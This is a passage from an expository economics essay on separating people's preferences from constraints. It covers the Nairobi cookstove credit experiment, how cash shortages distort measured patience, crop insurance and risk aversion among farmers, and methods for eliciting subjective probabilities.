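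The researchers tested two explanations for this gap by crossing two treatments. The first offered credit to about two thirds of participants, chosen at random, who could pay over three months at 1.16% interest a month, with either weekly or monthly deadlines. The second was a set of exercises meant to make people attend to the savings. For a month, participants assigned to the exercises received a text message every three days asking what they had spent on charcoal. They then wrote down what the stove would save them in each week of the coming year and how they would use the money, and had five minutes to think about it. The savings stayed on the screen while they answered the questions about price.

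The attention exercises raised willingness to pay by $0.44, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers can rule out an effect larger than $1.70. Credit raised it by $12.54, to about $25. The exercises had no clear additional effect on people with credit either, so there is little sign that inattention would still hold people back once they had credit. The $25 is close to what the stove saves in three months, the length of the loan. It is still far below $237, but a three-month loan doesn't let people draw on savings that arrive in the second year.

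At the shop price of $40, 0.6% of participants without credit would have bought the stove, and 6.9% of those with it. Someone watching only shop sales would have seen nearly everyone in both groups refuse, although credit had doubled what people would pay. At $30, the price of a smaller model that came out later, the shares would have been 6.9% and 34.2%. Refusals also lasted. Of the 385 participants who did not get a stove on the day, none had bought one a month later, and only 16 had after a year.

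Participants who used more charcoal would save more with the stove, but they did not offer more for it, even when they had credit. A system that gave stoves to the highest bidders would therefore not be giving them to the people who would save the most. Berkouwer and Dean suggest that people had a roughly accurate idea of the average saving but were unsure of their own. They warn against using willingness to pay to estimate welfare gains in settings like this one.

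### What else the loan changed

A lack of cash may explain only part of the $12.54, because a loan also moves the cost into the future, where people may not think about it. To check this, Berkouwer and Dean showed some participants in the attention exercises, chosen at random, their payments as well as their savings. This reminder reduced the effect of credit by $4.19, and they conclude that inattention to repayments accounts for about a third of the effect.

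Their regression suggests a more modest reading. The reminder lowered offers by only about $1.70 among people with credit. The rest of the $4.19 came from an only marginally significant $2.50 increase among people without credit, perhaps because they saw that a single payment would bring many weeks of savings. Even when people were reminded of the repayments, credit raised willingness to pay by more than $10.

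Default is a bigger worry, because someone who does not plan to repay can name any price. On average, borrowers repaid 72% of what they owed, and 13% of them repaid less than a tenth. The only penalty was losing the stove, and field officers took back just six. Most defaulters did pay something first, which would be odd if they had never meant to pay. The researchers also recalculated the effect on the harshest assumption, that all default was deliberate. They replaced each defaulter's stated limit with the amount the person actually paid, and credit still raised willingness to pay by $4.52. The average amount participants actually paid, counting those who did not buy as paying nothing, was also higher with credit, at $7.51 compared with $3.56 without it.

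The instructions may also have widened the gap. The script in Berkouwer and Dean's online appendix told people without credit to think only about the cash they had available right then, and to offer no more than that. All participants had a month's notice to set money aside, and those without credit had 12 extra hours to pay, but someone who could have borrowed from a sister that evening might have left that money out of their offer. The $12 therefore partly measures cash by design, which is another reason not to treat it as what the stove was worth to them.

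The remaining explanation is impatience, which is part of a person's values. In a working-paper version of the study, *Credit and attention in the adoption of profitable energy efficient technologies* (2020), Berkouwer and Dean calculated that impatience alone would explain the $12 if people had a discount factor of 0.88 per week, which makes a dollar next year worth about a tenth of a cent today. The savings in the published article imply an even lower factor, about 0.84. Such impatience is hard to believe of people who often said they had used the savings for school fees.

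However, the loan's effect does not by itself rule out impatience. A person with a weekly discount factor of 0.84 cares little about either future savings or future repayments. Such a person, if willing to pay $12 at once, would pay about $31 in weekly installments over three months. The loan in Nairobi had a smaller effect than that.

The response to the loan does show that people could not already borrow as much as they wanted at 1.16% a month. Anyone who could, however impatient, would already have borrowed until they no longer wanted another loan at that rate. More than a third of participants had also been refused a loan in the past year, and the median participant could borrow only $10 at short notice. But Berkouwer and Dean acknowledge that the shortage of cash may arise because lenders ration credit, or because people are so drawn to spending now that they never build up a reserve.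 In the second case, a trait of the person helped to produce the constraint. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring patience in a way that a lack of cash does not affect.

### Measuring patience with money

Researchers usually measure patience by offering people a choice between money now and more money later. If someone is indifferent between $1 today and $2 next week, the researcher concludes that the person's weekly discount factor is 1/2. This conclusion assumes narrow bracketing, meaning that people consider the experimental payments separately from the rest of their finances.

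Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, work out what happens if people don't do this. In their model, a person compares the good that a little extra money would do today with the good it would do next week. The person takes *a₀* today over *a₁* next week if

*a₁ / a₀ < u′(c₀) / (δ u′(c₁))*

Here *c₀* and *c₁* are the person's consumption in the two weeks, *u′* is the benefit of a little more consumption, and *δ* is the discount factor (*β* in the earlier formulas). The experiment measures the whole right-hand side, and *δ* is only one part of it.

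They illustrate this with two people who each have an income of 3 in each of two weeks and can borrow and save at zero interest. Their utility is the logarithm of consumption, so *u′(c)* is 1/*c*. The first person has a *δ* of 1 and consumes 3 each week. The second has a *δ* of 1/2 and consumes 4 and then 2. The right-hand side is 3/3 for the first person and 2/(1/2 × 4) for the second, which both equal 1. Both people are therefore indifferent between a dollar today and a dollar next week, although the second is far more impatient. The impatient person has already borrowed until borrowing more at the available interest rate was no longer worthwhile, so the experiment measures only that rate.

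A shortage of cash causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a perfectly patient person has twice as much to spend next week as this week, and cannot borrow. A little extra money does twice as much good this week, so this person would take $1 today over anything less than $2 next week. A researcher who assumed narrow bracketing would report a discount factor of 1/2 for this person, whose actual discount factor is 1.

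Most people can borrow some money, but not freely. Dean and Sautmann represent this with a personal interest rate that rises as savings fall. Someone facing such a rate should seem more patient when savings are high or after a windfall, and less patient after a theft or an illness. If people bracket narrowly, or can borrow as much as they like at a fixed rate, neither savings nor these events should affect how patient they seem.

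The researchers tested this with 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali. Each week for three consecutive weeks, heads of household chose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) in a week and amounts from 50 to 400 francs right away. Surveyors visited every week regardless, so waiting for the money took no extra effort. They also recorded each household's income and spending, so the researchers could compare the same household from week to week. Lasting differences in patience between households therefore could not produce the result.

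On average, people treated money now as worth 4.7 times as much as money next week. An unexpected expense from theft, damage or illness raised this figure by about 0.3. An extra $100 of income that the household could not easily control, such as rent or the repayment of a loan, lowered it by about 0.4. The figure also fell when households were adding to their savings. Labor income, which people can increase by working more when they need money, had no clear effect. If changes in patience were driving people's finances, rather than the reverse, the link should have been strongest for income people control.

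These effects support the model, but they are small. A $100 windfall moved the figure by less than a tenth, even though the average household's income was only about $59 a week. Weekly ups and downs explain some of the changes in measured patience but very little of its level. Part of the level may come from doubt about whether the surveyor would return, or from the bother of arranging a small loan. About a quarter of the participants took the earlier payment every time, and some of them may not have been weighing the options. Each week, between 5 and 10% chose 300 francs next week over 350 now, which impatience cannot explain. That choice makes sense for a household that has trouble keeping cash safe, because it leaves the money with the surveyor.

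Not everyone accepts that outside finances matter. *How Soon Is Now?* (2017), by Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, reports an experiment with 494 adults from two informal settlements in Nairobi. Each made 48 decisions about dividing a sum between an earlier and a later date, and every shilling they postponed grew by between 10% and 300%. The stakes were considerable, as the median payment exceeded four days' spending. The researchers sent all payments through a mobile phone service the participants already used, so later payments were no harder to collect.

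They reasoned that people with savings who thought about their finances as a whole would postpone the entire sum whenever the experiment paid more than they could earn elsewhere, since such people could live on their savings in the meantime. But most people with substantial savings sometimes split the money even when waiting four weeks would have doubled it. Measured patience was not significantly related to whether a person was short of cash, and people did not direct payments toward days when they expected to have little. They did favor payments that arrived straight after the session, and discounted everything later by an extra 8 to 10%. This extra discount nearly vanished when "today" meant the end of the working day. A wait of a few hours is unlikely to change anyone's finances much, so the extra discount seems to reflect how people think.

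Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that such choices reflect time preferences rather than market interest rates. Their results are good evidence that people do not exploit an experiment the way an investor would. But Dean and Sautmann's prediction for small payments holds even if people spend the money on the day it arrives, as long as they notice when money is tight. A comparison between people can also miss an effect that shows up within one household over time. For instance, a household that faces high interest rates may save more because of them, and so have both high savings and a strong preference for money now.

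Dean and Sautmann count five other studies that link measured patience to people's financial situation, and three that find no link. In one of the five, by Carvalho and colleagues, people showed a special preference for immediate money before payday but not after it. Both sides are probably partly right, in that people's answers reflect both their patience and how much they need the money. A researcher who has only the answers cannot tell how much each contributes.

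The dispute matters less for the stove, because impatience alone does not explain the $12 that people offered, whichever side is right. Berkouwer and Dean's appendix uses discount factors from a later version of the Nairobi study, which are 0.942 per week and a further 0.924 for anything that is not immediate. These imply that people are very impatient, valuing a dollar next year at about 4 cents today. Even so, two years of charcoal savings would be worth about $34 today, almost three times what people offered. If a lack of cash made the participants in that later study look less patient than they were, the stove was worth more than $34.

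### Using effort instead of money

Another approach is to ask people to schedule something they cannot borrow or save. Augenblick and colleagues had people divide tedious tasks between dates and found a clear tendency to put work off, but only limited evidence of a similar preference for immediate money. This is what one would expect if people can borrow and save money but not effort. For the same reason, some researchers use rewards that people consume on the spot.

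Berkouwer and Dean chose effort tasks in Nairobi so that changes in people's access to credit would not distort the results. Participants counted triangles, circles and crosses on pages, and decided how many pages to do at one visit and how many at the next. The researchers varied the exchange rate, so putting off a page could mean doing more or fewer pages later. Most people chose about the same number whatever the rate, and the researchers concluded that many had not understood it. So they relied on the simplest choice, in which one page now replaced one page later, and treated the results as only suggestive.

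Effort tasks are thus the better choice when participants understand them and their finances are unstable, or when a researcher wants to compare the patience of rich and poor people. But choices in these tasks also depend on how scarce a person's time is. Someone with a sick child this week will put off the counting, and an observer who doesn't know about the child will record impatience. People can also reschedule their other work around the experiment, as Dean and Sautmann note. Money is still the better measure for predicting who will buy a stove at a given price, because that prediction should include the lack of cash.

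### Which test to run

The first step is to find out whether the product is worth having in the buyer's circumstances. Berkouwer and Dean note that demand for improved stoves was low in many earlier trials because the stoves worked poorly in people's homes. A lack of cash isn't needed to explain those refusals. Where stoves did work, some trials found that financing increased adoption, as it did in Nairobi. Offering the product at a random price, like the one in the envelope, lets researchers measure benefit and demand in the same experiment. They can also detect changes in willingness to pay that wouldn't affect purchases at the shop price.

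The next step is to change people's access to cash without changing the price. Two good ways to do this are to lend people the full price, to be spent only on the product, and to give them the same amount in cash. These methods give different information. The table shows who would buy fertilizer after a loan of 20, repayable at harvest, or a gift of 20 at planting.

| Why the farmer does not buy | Loan for fertilizer only | Gift of cash |
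|---|---|---|
| Has only 15 in cash | Yes | Yes |
| Would spend the 20 on food worth 45 | Yes | Only if another 20 of food is worth less than 30 |
| Has a discount factor of 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Has a dislike of fertilizer worth 12 | No | No |
| Has a dislike worth 12 and does not expect to repay | Yes | No |

A farmer who buys after the gift was short of cash. A farmer who buys only with the loan may be hungry, impatient or planning not to repay. A larger gift would help identify the hungry farmer, who will buy fertilizer once there is enough food. Repayment records would help identify the farmer who borrows without meaning to repay. The observer should compare the money that comes in with and without credit, as in the Nairobi study, and should remind some borrowers of their payments before they decide. If demand disappears after the reminder, people had overlooked the cost.

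Restricting how the borrower spends the loan also matters. If the hungry household can spend the 20 on anything, it may buy more food, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it has no interest in fertilizer. Berkouwer and Dean make a similar point about general credit, which people may keep for emergencies. But because a loan for one product also reminds people of it, the comparison group should hear about the product just as often.

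Refusing the loan is not strong evidence of dislike, because the farmer may be pessimistic about the harvest or afraid of owing 20 after a bad year in which the fertilizer paid nothing. In Nairobi, most of the participants who had not borrowed in the past year said it was because they worried about being unable to repay.

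## Telling exposure to risk from dislike of risk

A farmer's fear of owing 20 after a bad year may come from risk aversion, which is part of the farmer's values, or from risk exposure, which is not. Someone with ordinary risk aversion will turn down a profitable investment if failure would leave them too little to live on.

Suppose the farmer earns 100 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, has enough cash at planting, and knows that good and bad years are equally likely. The farmer's utility is the logarithm of income, so a little extra money adds twice as much utility in a bad year as in a good one. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, the farmer prefers the option whose good-year and bad-year incomes have the larger product. Fertilizer would raise income in a good year to 140 but cut it in a bad year to 30. Average income would rise from 75 to 85, but the product would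 fall from 5,000 to 4,200, so the farmer declines.

Now an insurer offers a policy that costs 20 and pays 40 after a bad year, with the premium and any payout both due at harvest. On average, the policy breaks even.

| What the farmer buys | Good year | Bad year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Fertilizer | 140 | 30 | 4,200 |
| Insurance | 80 | 70 | 5,600 |
| Both | 120 | 50 | 6,000 |

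With the policy available, the farmer buys both. The farmer's values are the same as before, but a bad year now does less harm.

Savings have a similar effect. A neighbor with the same utility function and more than 40 in stored grain would buy fertilizer without insurance. For the same reason, a cash gift of more than 40 would persuade the farmer to buy, even though the farmer was never short of cash. So when an experimenter uses a large gift to test for a shortage of cash, the gift may instead work by relieving a fear of loss.

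### Cash and insurance in Ghana

Karlan, Osei and colleagues compared the two obstacles in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints* (2014) by giving cash to some maize farmers in northern Ghana and insurance to others. In earlier trials on farmers' plots there, spending $60 more per acre on fertilizer and the labor it required produced $215 of extra crops, yet the median farmer used no farm chemicals. In group discussions before the experiment, farmers most often blamed a lack of capital.

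In the working-paper version, Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2012) show that free insurance should have opposite effects depending on the obstacle. If farmers are short of cash but relatives and neighbors already share every loss, free insurance should reduce investment. It promises more money later, so farmers have less reason to go without food now for the sake of the harvest. If farmers can borrow but nobody shares their losses, free insurance should increase investment. With even odds and no interest, a little more fertilizer is then worth buying if each unit spent on it returns, in a good year, more than

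*1 + u′(c_bad) / u′(c_good)*

Here *c_bad* and *c_good* are consumption in bad and good years, and *u′* is the benefit of a little more consumption. In the invented example, this threshold is 1 + 100/50, or 3. Spending 20 on fertilizer returns 60, also a ratio of 3, so even a tiny purchase gains the farmer nothing. The insurance policy lowers the threshold to about 2.1, while a gift of 20 lowers it only to about 2.7.

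The researchers randomly assigned 502 households to receive cash (117 households), rainfall insurance (135), both (95) or neither (155). The cash averaged $420 per farmer. The insurance paid out if a month had too many dry or wet days, and every farmer accepted it. In the second year, the researchers gave cash to a new group and sold insurance at random prices.

Over the two years, farmers in the control group spent an average of $2,058 on their farms. Insurance raised spending by $266, cash alone by $2, and the two together by $338. Some insured farmers received a payout during the first season, which could have funded part of the increase. But insured farmers also cultivated about one more acre, and farmers prepare their land before any payout could arrive. They also moved land into maize, which depends heavily on rain. Karlan and colleagues conclude that uninsured risk limited investment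 more than a lack of cash did.

The evidence that insurance increased investment is stronger than the evidence that cash had no effect. The estimate for cash is so imprecise that the true effect could be almost $300, and farmers who received only cash did spend $56 more on chemicals. It's also unclear whether the extra investment paid off. Insured farmers' harvests were worth $104 more, which is less than the extra spending and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That comparison depends on the weather in two years and on the researchers' choice to value family labor at local wages.

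### Safer seeds and guaranteed loans

Other trials find that farmers invest more when a bad year would hurt them less. *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture* (Boucher, Carter and colleagues, 2021) cites seven studies, including the one in Ghana, in which insurance raised investment, usually by 15 to 30%.

Seeds can limit losses too. In *Technological Innovations, Downside Risk, and the Modernization of Agriculture* (2016), Emerick, de Janvry and colleagues gave flood-tolerant rice seed to five farmers in each of 64 villages in Odisha, India. The seed is almost identical to a popular local variety, except that it survives floods of up to about two weeks. There was no flood in the second year, so the seed had no advantage. Yet the farmers who had received it spent about 10% more on fertilizer and harvested about 10% more rice.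 The extra spending was entirely on fertilizers that farmers apply early, while a flood could still destroy the crop. Some farmers may have spent more because the seed also raised the income they could expect. Emerick and colleagues found no sign of this, but their experiment was not designed to rule it out.

In Bangladesh, a promise of credit worked much like insurance. Lane (2024), in *Adapting to Climate Risk With Guaranteed Credit*, arranged for the microfinance lender BRAC to tell clients, a month before planting, that they could borrow if a flood came. The offer covered 100 branches, with another 100 for comparison. Clients with the guarantee cultivated 18% more land. In areas that had no flood, their crop output was 35% higher. Extra cash can't explain this increase, since nobody there could take the loan.

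These farmers had apparently feared being short of cash after a flood, so a lack of credit was part of their exposure to risk. Karlan and colleagues similarly say that farmers in Ghana may respond strongly to insurance because they expect to be unable to borrow after a drought. An observer therefore needs to know how much people could borrow both at planting and after a bad year.

Risk is not the main obstacle in every case. The stove in Nairobi saved fuel whatever the weather, and credit alone doubled what people were willing to pay for it.

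### Why people refuse insurance

If risk holds farmers back, we would expect them to want insurance. But Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, reports that low demand has kept commercial markets for weather insurance from growing. Farmers who dislike risk might still turn down insurance because of when they have to pay for it, or because they doubt the insurer will pay them, so low demand alone doesn't show that they are indifferent to risk.

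Insurers usually charge at planting, when cash is scarce. Cash was worth 2.25 times as much to the hungry household at planting as at harvest, so a premium of 20 at planting would cost it the equivalent of 45 at harvest. Since the policy never pays more than 40, the household would refuse the policy however much it disliked risk.

Casaburi and Willis (2018), in *Time versus State in Insurance*, tested how the timing of payment affected demand for crop insurance among 605 sugarcane farmers in Kenya. The insurance was offered by the company that bought their cane. When farmers had to pay upfront, only 5% bought it, and a 30% discount raised that to 6%. When the company instead deducted the premium, with interest, from its payment for the harvest more than a year later, 72% bought it. Someone who saw only the upfront sales would have concluded that almost nobody wanted insurance.

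Lack of cash explains only some of the difference. In a second experiment, the researchers first gave some farmers enough cash to cover the premium. This raised purchases of the standard policy by 20 percentage points, still far below 72%. In a third experiment, farmers chose between a free policy and its price in cash. They chose the policy 21 percentage points more often when they would receive either one in a month instead of immediately. Casaburi and Willis attribute this to a special preference for immediate money.

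Farmers could also avoid a premium due at harvest by illegally selling their cane to someone else. Historically, at most 12% had done so, but 52% did after the company ran into financial trouble and temporarily closed its factory. Casaburi and Willis argue that a chance of escaping the premium works much like a discount, and the discount they tried had barely affected demand.

Distrust can stop people from buying insurance even when the timing suits them. Many policies pay according to rainfall or satellite readings instead of actual losses, so a farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing. Suppose the farmer in the example thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the insurer won't pay after a bad year. The worst result with the policy is then an income of 30, or 10 with fertilizer too, compared with 50 if the farmer buys neither. The farmer does best to buy neither. A farmer who did not mind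 risk would refuse the policy because it loses money on average, and an extremely cautious one because it makes the worst result worse.

In Ghana, 40 to 50% of farmers bought insurance at a price equal to its average payout. Farmers who had held a policy the previous year but received no payout were 17 to 18 percentage points less likely to buy than farmers who had held no policy. Demand was higher among people whose friends had received payouts. Karlan and colleagues think farmers were revising their trust in the insurer, although some may have been misjudging the chance of bad weather. If they are right about trust, a dry spell that triggers a payout would make a farmer look more risk averse the next year, although only the farmer's trust had changed.

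### Estimating risk aversion from choices

Researchers often describe risk aversion with the utility function *u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)*, which becomes the logarithm when *γ* is 1. A higher *γ* means a stronger dislike of risk. If the farmer refuses fertilizer without insurance, an observer who knows that the farmer earns 100 or 50 can conclude that *γ* is above about 0.6. An observer who wrongly thinks the farmer also has 100 in savings will conclude that *γ* is above about 1.5, which excludes the true value of 1.

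To estimate risk aversion from real purchases, a researcher needs a choice that affects only money. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer has to pay. On average, customers could lower their deductible by $182 by paying $55 more for their policy. Someone who cares only about average cost would accept this offer if they expected more than 0.3 claims a year. Customers averaged 0.245 claims a year, yet 18% of them paid for the lower deductible.

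Those customers might have disliked risk more than others, or they might have known that they were more likely to have an accident. Cohen and Einav assumed that customers knew their own accident risk, and used the customers' later claims to estimate how much that risk varied. They then used differences in the prices offered to customers to estimate risk aversion. By their estimates, most customers were close to indifferent to risk at these stakes, but a substantial minority were quite averse. A person with average risk aversion would accept a coin toss to win $100 only if the possible loss was less than $56.

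This method separates risk aversion from accident risk, but not from wealth. It measures how much people dislike a gamble of a fixed size, given their wealth. Two people with logarithmic utility would get different estimates if one had twice the income of the other. Cohen and Einav acknowledge that their estimates combine wealth with attitudes to risk. But wealth can't fully explain the differences in their estimates, because customers who seemed richer were on the whole more averse to these gambles, and logarithmic utility implies they would be less averse.

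The choice of model matters as well. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, imagine households that each have a 5% chance of losing 10,000. If *r* measures risk aversion, the most a household will pay for full insurance is the *z* that solves

*exp(rz) = 0.05 exp(10,000r) + 0.95*

A household that would pay 1,500, three times its average loss, has an *r* of about 0.00022 if it judges the chance of a loss correctly, or about 0.00009 if it treats that chance as 10%. For a policy with a deductible of 2,500, it would pay about 1,340 in the first case and about 1,220 in the second. Observing demand for both policies could help to show which explanation is right.

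Lotteries let a researcher set the odds. The Mind and Behaviour Research Group's *Measuring Risk Attitudes in the Field* notes that simple measures are quicker and easier for participants to understand, while more complicated ones allow more formal estimates, such as bounds on a measure like *γ*. With either kind, as with choices between money now and money later, the researcher has to decide whether people consider the lottery separately from the rest of their money. If a coin toss pays 20 or 80, someone with logarithmic utility who considers it separately would want at least 40 for certain to give it up. Someone with the same utility who adds the prize to an income of 75 would want at least 46 or so. A researcher who assumed that this second person considered the toss separately would estimate a *γ* of about 0.4 instead of 1. Barseghyan and colleagues call for more research on how people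 relate such choices to the rest of their money, and on whether risk preferences stay the same from one setting to another.

### Risks and support the observer cannot see

Even a correct figure for farm income leaves out background risk, the other risks a person faces at the same time. Suppose the neighbor has 60 in stored grain, and so without fertilizer has 160 in a good year and 110 in a bad one. This neighbor buys fertilizer. But suppose the neighbor also has a brother in the city who, whatever the weather, is equally likely to send 50 or to need 50. Average income is unchanged, but there are now four equally likely results. Their product is about 222 million without fertilizer and 210 million with it, so the neighbor doesn't buy it. An observer who knows about the harvest and the grain but not the brother will conclude that *γ* is above about 1.2, although it is still 1.

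People also differ in how much one risk puts them off taking another, a trait economists call temperance. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured temperance in 658 adolescents. They also measured prudence, which makes people save more when the future is uncertain. Both traits were strongly related to the adolescents' behavior in areas such as health, addiction and money. Schneider and Sutter show that ignoring these traits can lead to misleading conclusions about how risk preferences affect behavior.

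Support from relatives has the opposite effect to background risk. Suppose the farmer's relatives would top up any income below 50 to 50. Fertilizer alone now gives 140 or 50, which is better than the 120 or 50 from fertilizer with insurance, so the farmer buys the fertilizer and refuses the policy. To an observer who doesn't know about the relatives, the farmer seems not to dislike risk at all, because the policy appears to reduce risk without lowering average income.

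A gift of 40 would change the farmer's decision about insurance. After a bad year, the farmer would then have 90 with the policy and 70 without it, and the relatives wouldn't step in for someone with 70. Karlan and colleagues considered whether this explained why cash grants raised the share of farmers buying insurance at a low price from 70% to 78% in their study. But wealthier households were no more likely to buy, which counts against this explanation. The grants may instead have increased farmers' trust in the organization that sold the insurance, or made them want to return a favor.

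An observer who wants to estimate a household's risk aversion therefore needs to know what it would have to live on after a bad year, not just its average income. The observer should ask about income in good and bad years, stored food, livestock and savings, and which other losses could come at the same time. The observer should also ask who would lend or give the household money in a bad year, and who would ask it for help. In Ghana, the median farmer's harvest was worth about $950, while the average household's livestock and grain together were worth about $880. Most of these households had no formal savings, so a failed harvest could cost a typical household more than all its reserves.

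## Measuring beliefs instead of assuming them

A farmer may offer little for an insurance policy because they doubt the insurer will pay or because they have little use for the money. The same ambiguity arises with any product that may not work. Suppose two people who care only about average gains would each pay up to 20 for a treatment against crop blight. One thinks it works half the time and values a saved crop at 40. The other thinks it works a quarter of the time and values a saved crop at 80. Each person's limit is the probability multiplied by the value, so an observer who knows only the limit can't work out either one.

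If both people learn that the treatment works half the time, one still offers 20 and the other now offers 40. If the seller charges only when the treatment works, one will agree to pay up to 40 and the other up to 80. The most a buyer will agree to pay on these terms shows how much they value the crop, whatever they believe about the treatment, because they pay only when it works. This method requires that the buyer trusts the seller to keep to the terms, and that money is worth as much to the buyer when the treatment succeeds as when it fails.

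### When money is worth more in a bad year

The second condition often fails. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs, such as a good or a bad year. Suppose the farmer can trade tickets that pay 1 after a good year for tickets that pay 1 after a bad year, and will give up at most two good-year tickets for one bad-year ticket. The farmer may think bad years are twice as likely as good ones, or may think they are equally likely but value money twice as much in a bad year.

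An observer who knows the farmer's income and utility function can correct for the second possibility. But money can also matter more for reasons that don't show up in income, such as illness, and then the observer can't separate probabilities from utilities using bets alone. Expected utility is the sum over states of *p(s)u(c, s)*, where *p(s)* is the probability of state *s* and *u(c, s)* is the utility of consuming *c* in it. Replacing each *p(s)* with some other positive probability *q(s)*, and each *u(c, s)* with *u(c, s)p(s)/q(s)*, leaves the expected utility of every bet unchanged, so the farmer would make the same choices.

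Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic attempt to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices. His theorem yields a single set of probabilities only under the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms require people to rank outcomes the same way in every state, but that does not guarantee equal utilities. A farmer who always prefers more money to less meets the requirement even if money matters twice as much in a bad year. Robert Aumann raised this objection in a 1971 letter to Savage. He described a man whose wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would overestimate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

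Later theorists found ways to separate beliefs from values, all of which need more evidence than bets provide. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state occurs, since the effort they make to bring about a state shows how much they want it. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind added people's answers about what they would choose under stated probabilities.

If utility is the same in every state, an observer can check beliefs against events. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) gives a test for an observer who sees many choices and what happened after each. For example, a farmer who cares only about money buys fertilizer when the chance of a good year seems better than 1 in 3. If good years follow only a fifth of the purchases, the farmer has been too optimistic. But if utility depends on the state, the same record could come from a farmer who judges the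 odds correctly and values money more in good years.

### Assuming that people are right

Economists usually assume that people have rational expectations. They estimate from records how often each result follows each action, and treat those frequencies as the person's beliefs. People might form such beliefs by watching those who chose before them. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, repeat two objections that the economist Charles Manski raised in 1993: the world may have changed since the earlier group made its choices, and the later group may not have seen everything that happened to the earlier one. For example, a farmer's parents may have farmed in a wetter climate, or the farmer's neighbors may keep quiet about their harvests.

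Mistakes in people's beliefs can be large enough to distort estimates of their values. An and colleagues cite work by Heimer and colleagues, who compared official mortality statistics with people's beliefs about how long they would live. Errors in these beliefs led young people to save 30% too little and retired people to draw down their savings 15% too slowly. An economist who assumed that everyone knew the statistics would have to conclude that the young were impatient and the old unusually fond of saving.

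Some methods make the assumption without ever writing it down. Model-free inverse reinforcement learning does not estimate the probabilities *p(s′ | s, a)* at all. It takes recorded sequences of a state, an action and the state that followed, and works out the value of an action from what actually happened next. This saves a great deal of computation, but Rawat and Rust point out that it implicitly assumes rational expectations. It will therefore put a pessimistic farmer's refusal down to dislike, and because nobody has to type in the assumption, the error is easy to overlook. (Some reward-learning algorithms do estimate beliefs, at the price of other assumptions.)

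### Asking for probabilities

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. Manski has long urged economists to do this and to use the answers in their models instead of assuming rational expectations. Many doubted that it would work with people who had little schooling. *Measuring Subjective Expectations in Developing Countries*, by Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, reviewed the evidence and found these doubts mostly unjustified. People in developing countries could generally understand and answer questions about probability, the questions did not take too long, and the answers helped predict what people later did.

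Interviewers usually ask people to divide beans or stones between the possible results, rather than asking for a percentage, and explain that more beans mean a greater chance. In Kenya and Ethiopia, for example, household heads sorted twelve stones into three piles for a rainy season that was wetter than normal, normal or drier than normal. For a quantity such as earnings or crop yield, people place the beans on a sheet of paper marked with ranges, or bins. The interviewer can check that people have understood by asking about overlapping events, since nobody should put more beans on rain within a week than on rain within a month.

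An answer of this kind can narrow the range of possible values considerably. For the farmer who buys fertilizer in 27% of springs, the choices alone were consistent with a dislike anywhere from 0 to 20. If the farmer puts 5 of 20 beans on a good year, rounding to the nearest bean, then the farmer believes the probability of a good year is between 22.5% and 27.5%, which puts the dislike between 3.5 and 6.5.

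Rounding causes more trouble with only ten beans. Three beans could mean anything from 25% to 35%. Since fertilizer breaks even at 1 in 3, an observer could not tell whether the farmer expects it to make or lose money. People also round more coarsely than ten beans require, often to the nearest quarter or half.

Answers of one half need particular care. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people often say "50" when they mean that they have no idea. In the farmer's case, one half is the correct answer, so a farmer who had no idea would seem to know the right probability. It can help to follow up by asking whether the two results seem equally likely or the person is just unsure.

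The form of the question can also influence the answer. Preset bins hint at which values are normal. Interviewers can instead ask for the lowest and highest values the person can imagine and divide up that range, but a person who forgets about disasters will leave them out. Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2010) compared the two approaches in an experiment in India, and also varied the number of beans and the order of the questions. None of these changes made much difference to the answers, though using more beans and more preset bins did make them more accurate. The experiment does not settle whether people say what they think to a stranger who may be selling something.

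Researchers sometimes pay people for accuracy. Holt and Smith did so in laboratory experiments, using a procedure similar to the sealed prices in Nairobi. In the usual version, a person reports the probability of an event, and the experimenter draws a number between 0 and 100%. If the number is higher than the report, the person enters a lottery with that chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, the person wins the prize if the event happens. An honest report gives the best chance of the prize, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

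When people are paid for reporting their beliefs, an honest report does not always earn them the most useful prize. Suppose the event is a bad year, the farmer thinks it has a 1 in 2 chance, and the prize is worth 2 to him in a bad year and 1 in a good one. Betting on the bad year is then worth 1 on average. A lottery for the same prize, with a chance *r* of winning, pays out in either kind of year, so it is worth 1.5*r*. The farmer is indifferent between the two when *r* is 2/3, so he does best to report 2/3, the same wrong belief an observer might infer from his trade in tickets. Payment therefore works less well for droughts, which change how much the prize is worth, than for colored balls in a laboratory. For droughts, an unpaid question may be the better measure.

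### Inferring beliefs from choices

An observer who knows what people wanted can infer their beliefs from what they did, even if they made their choices decades ago and can no longer be interviewed.

Laboratory experiments make beliefs easier to measure because the experimenter sets the goal. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages. The students knew the mix of colors in each cage and the odds that a die roll had picked each cage. They then said which cage was in use, and many could earn a bonus of $10 or $20 for being right. Someone who wants the bonus will name the cage that seems more likely, so an observer can work out how people combine the odds and the draws by comparing their answers as both vary. The students' chance of being right was more than 96% of the best achievable, but a significant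 share of them gave too much weight either to the draws or to the original odds.

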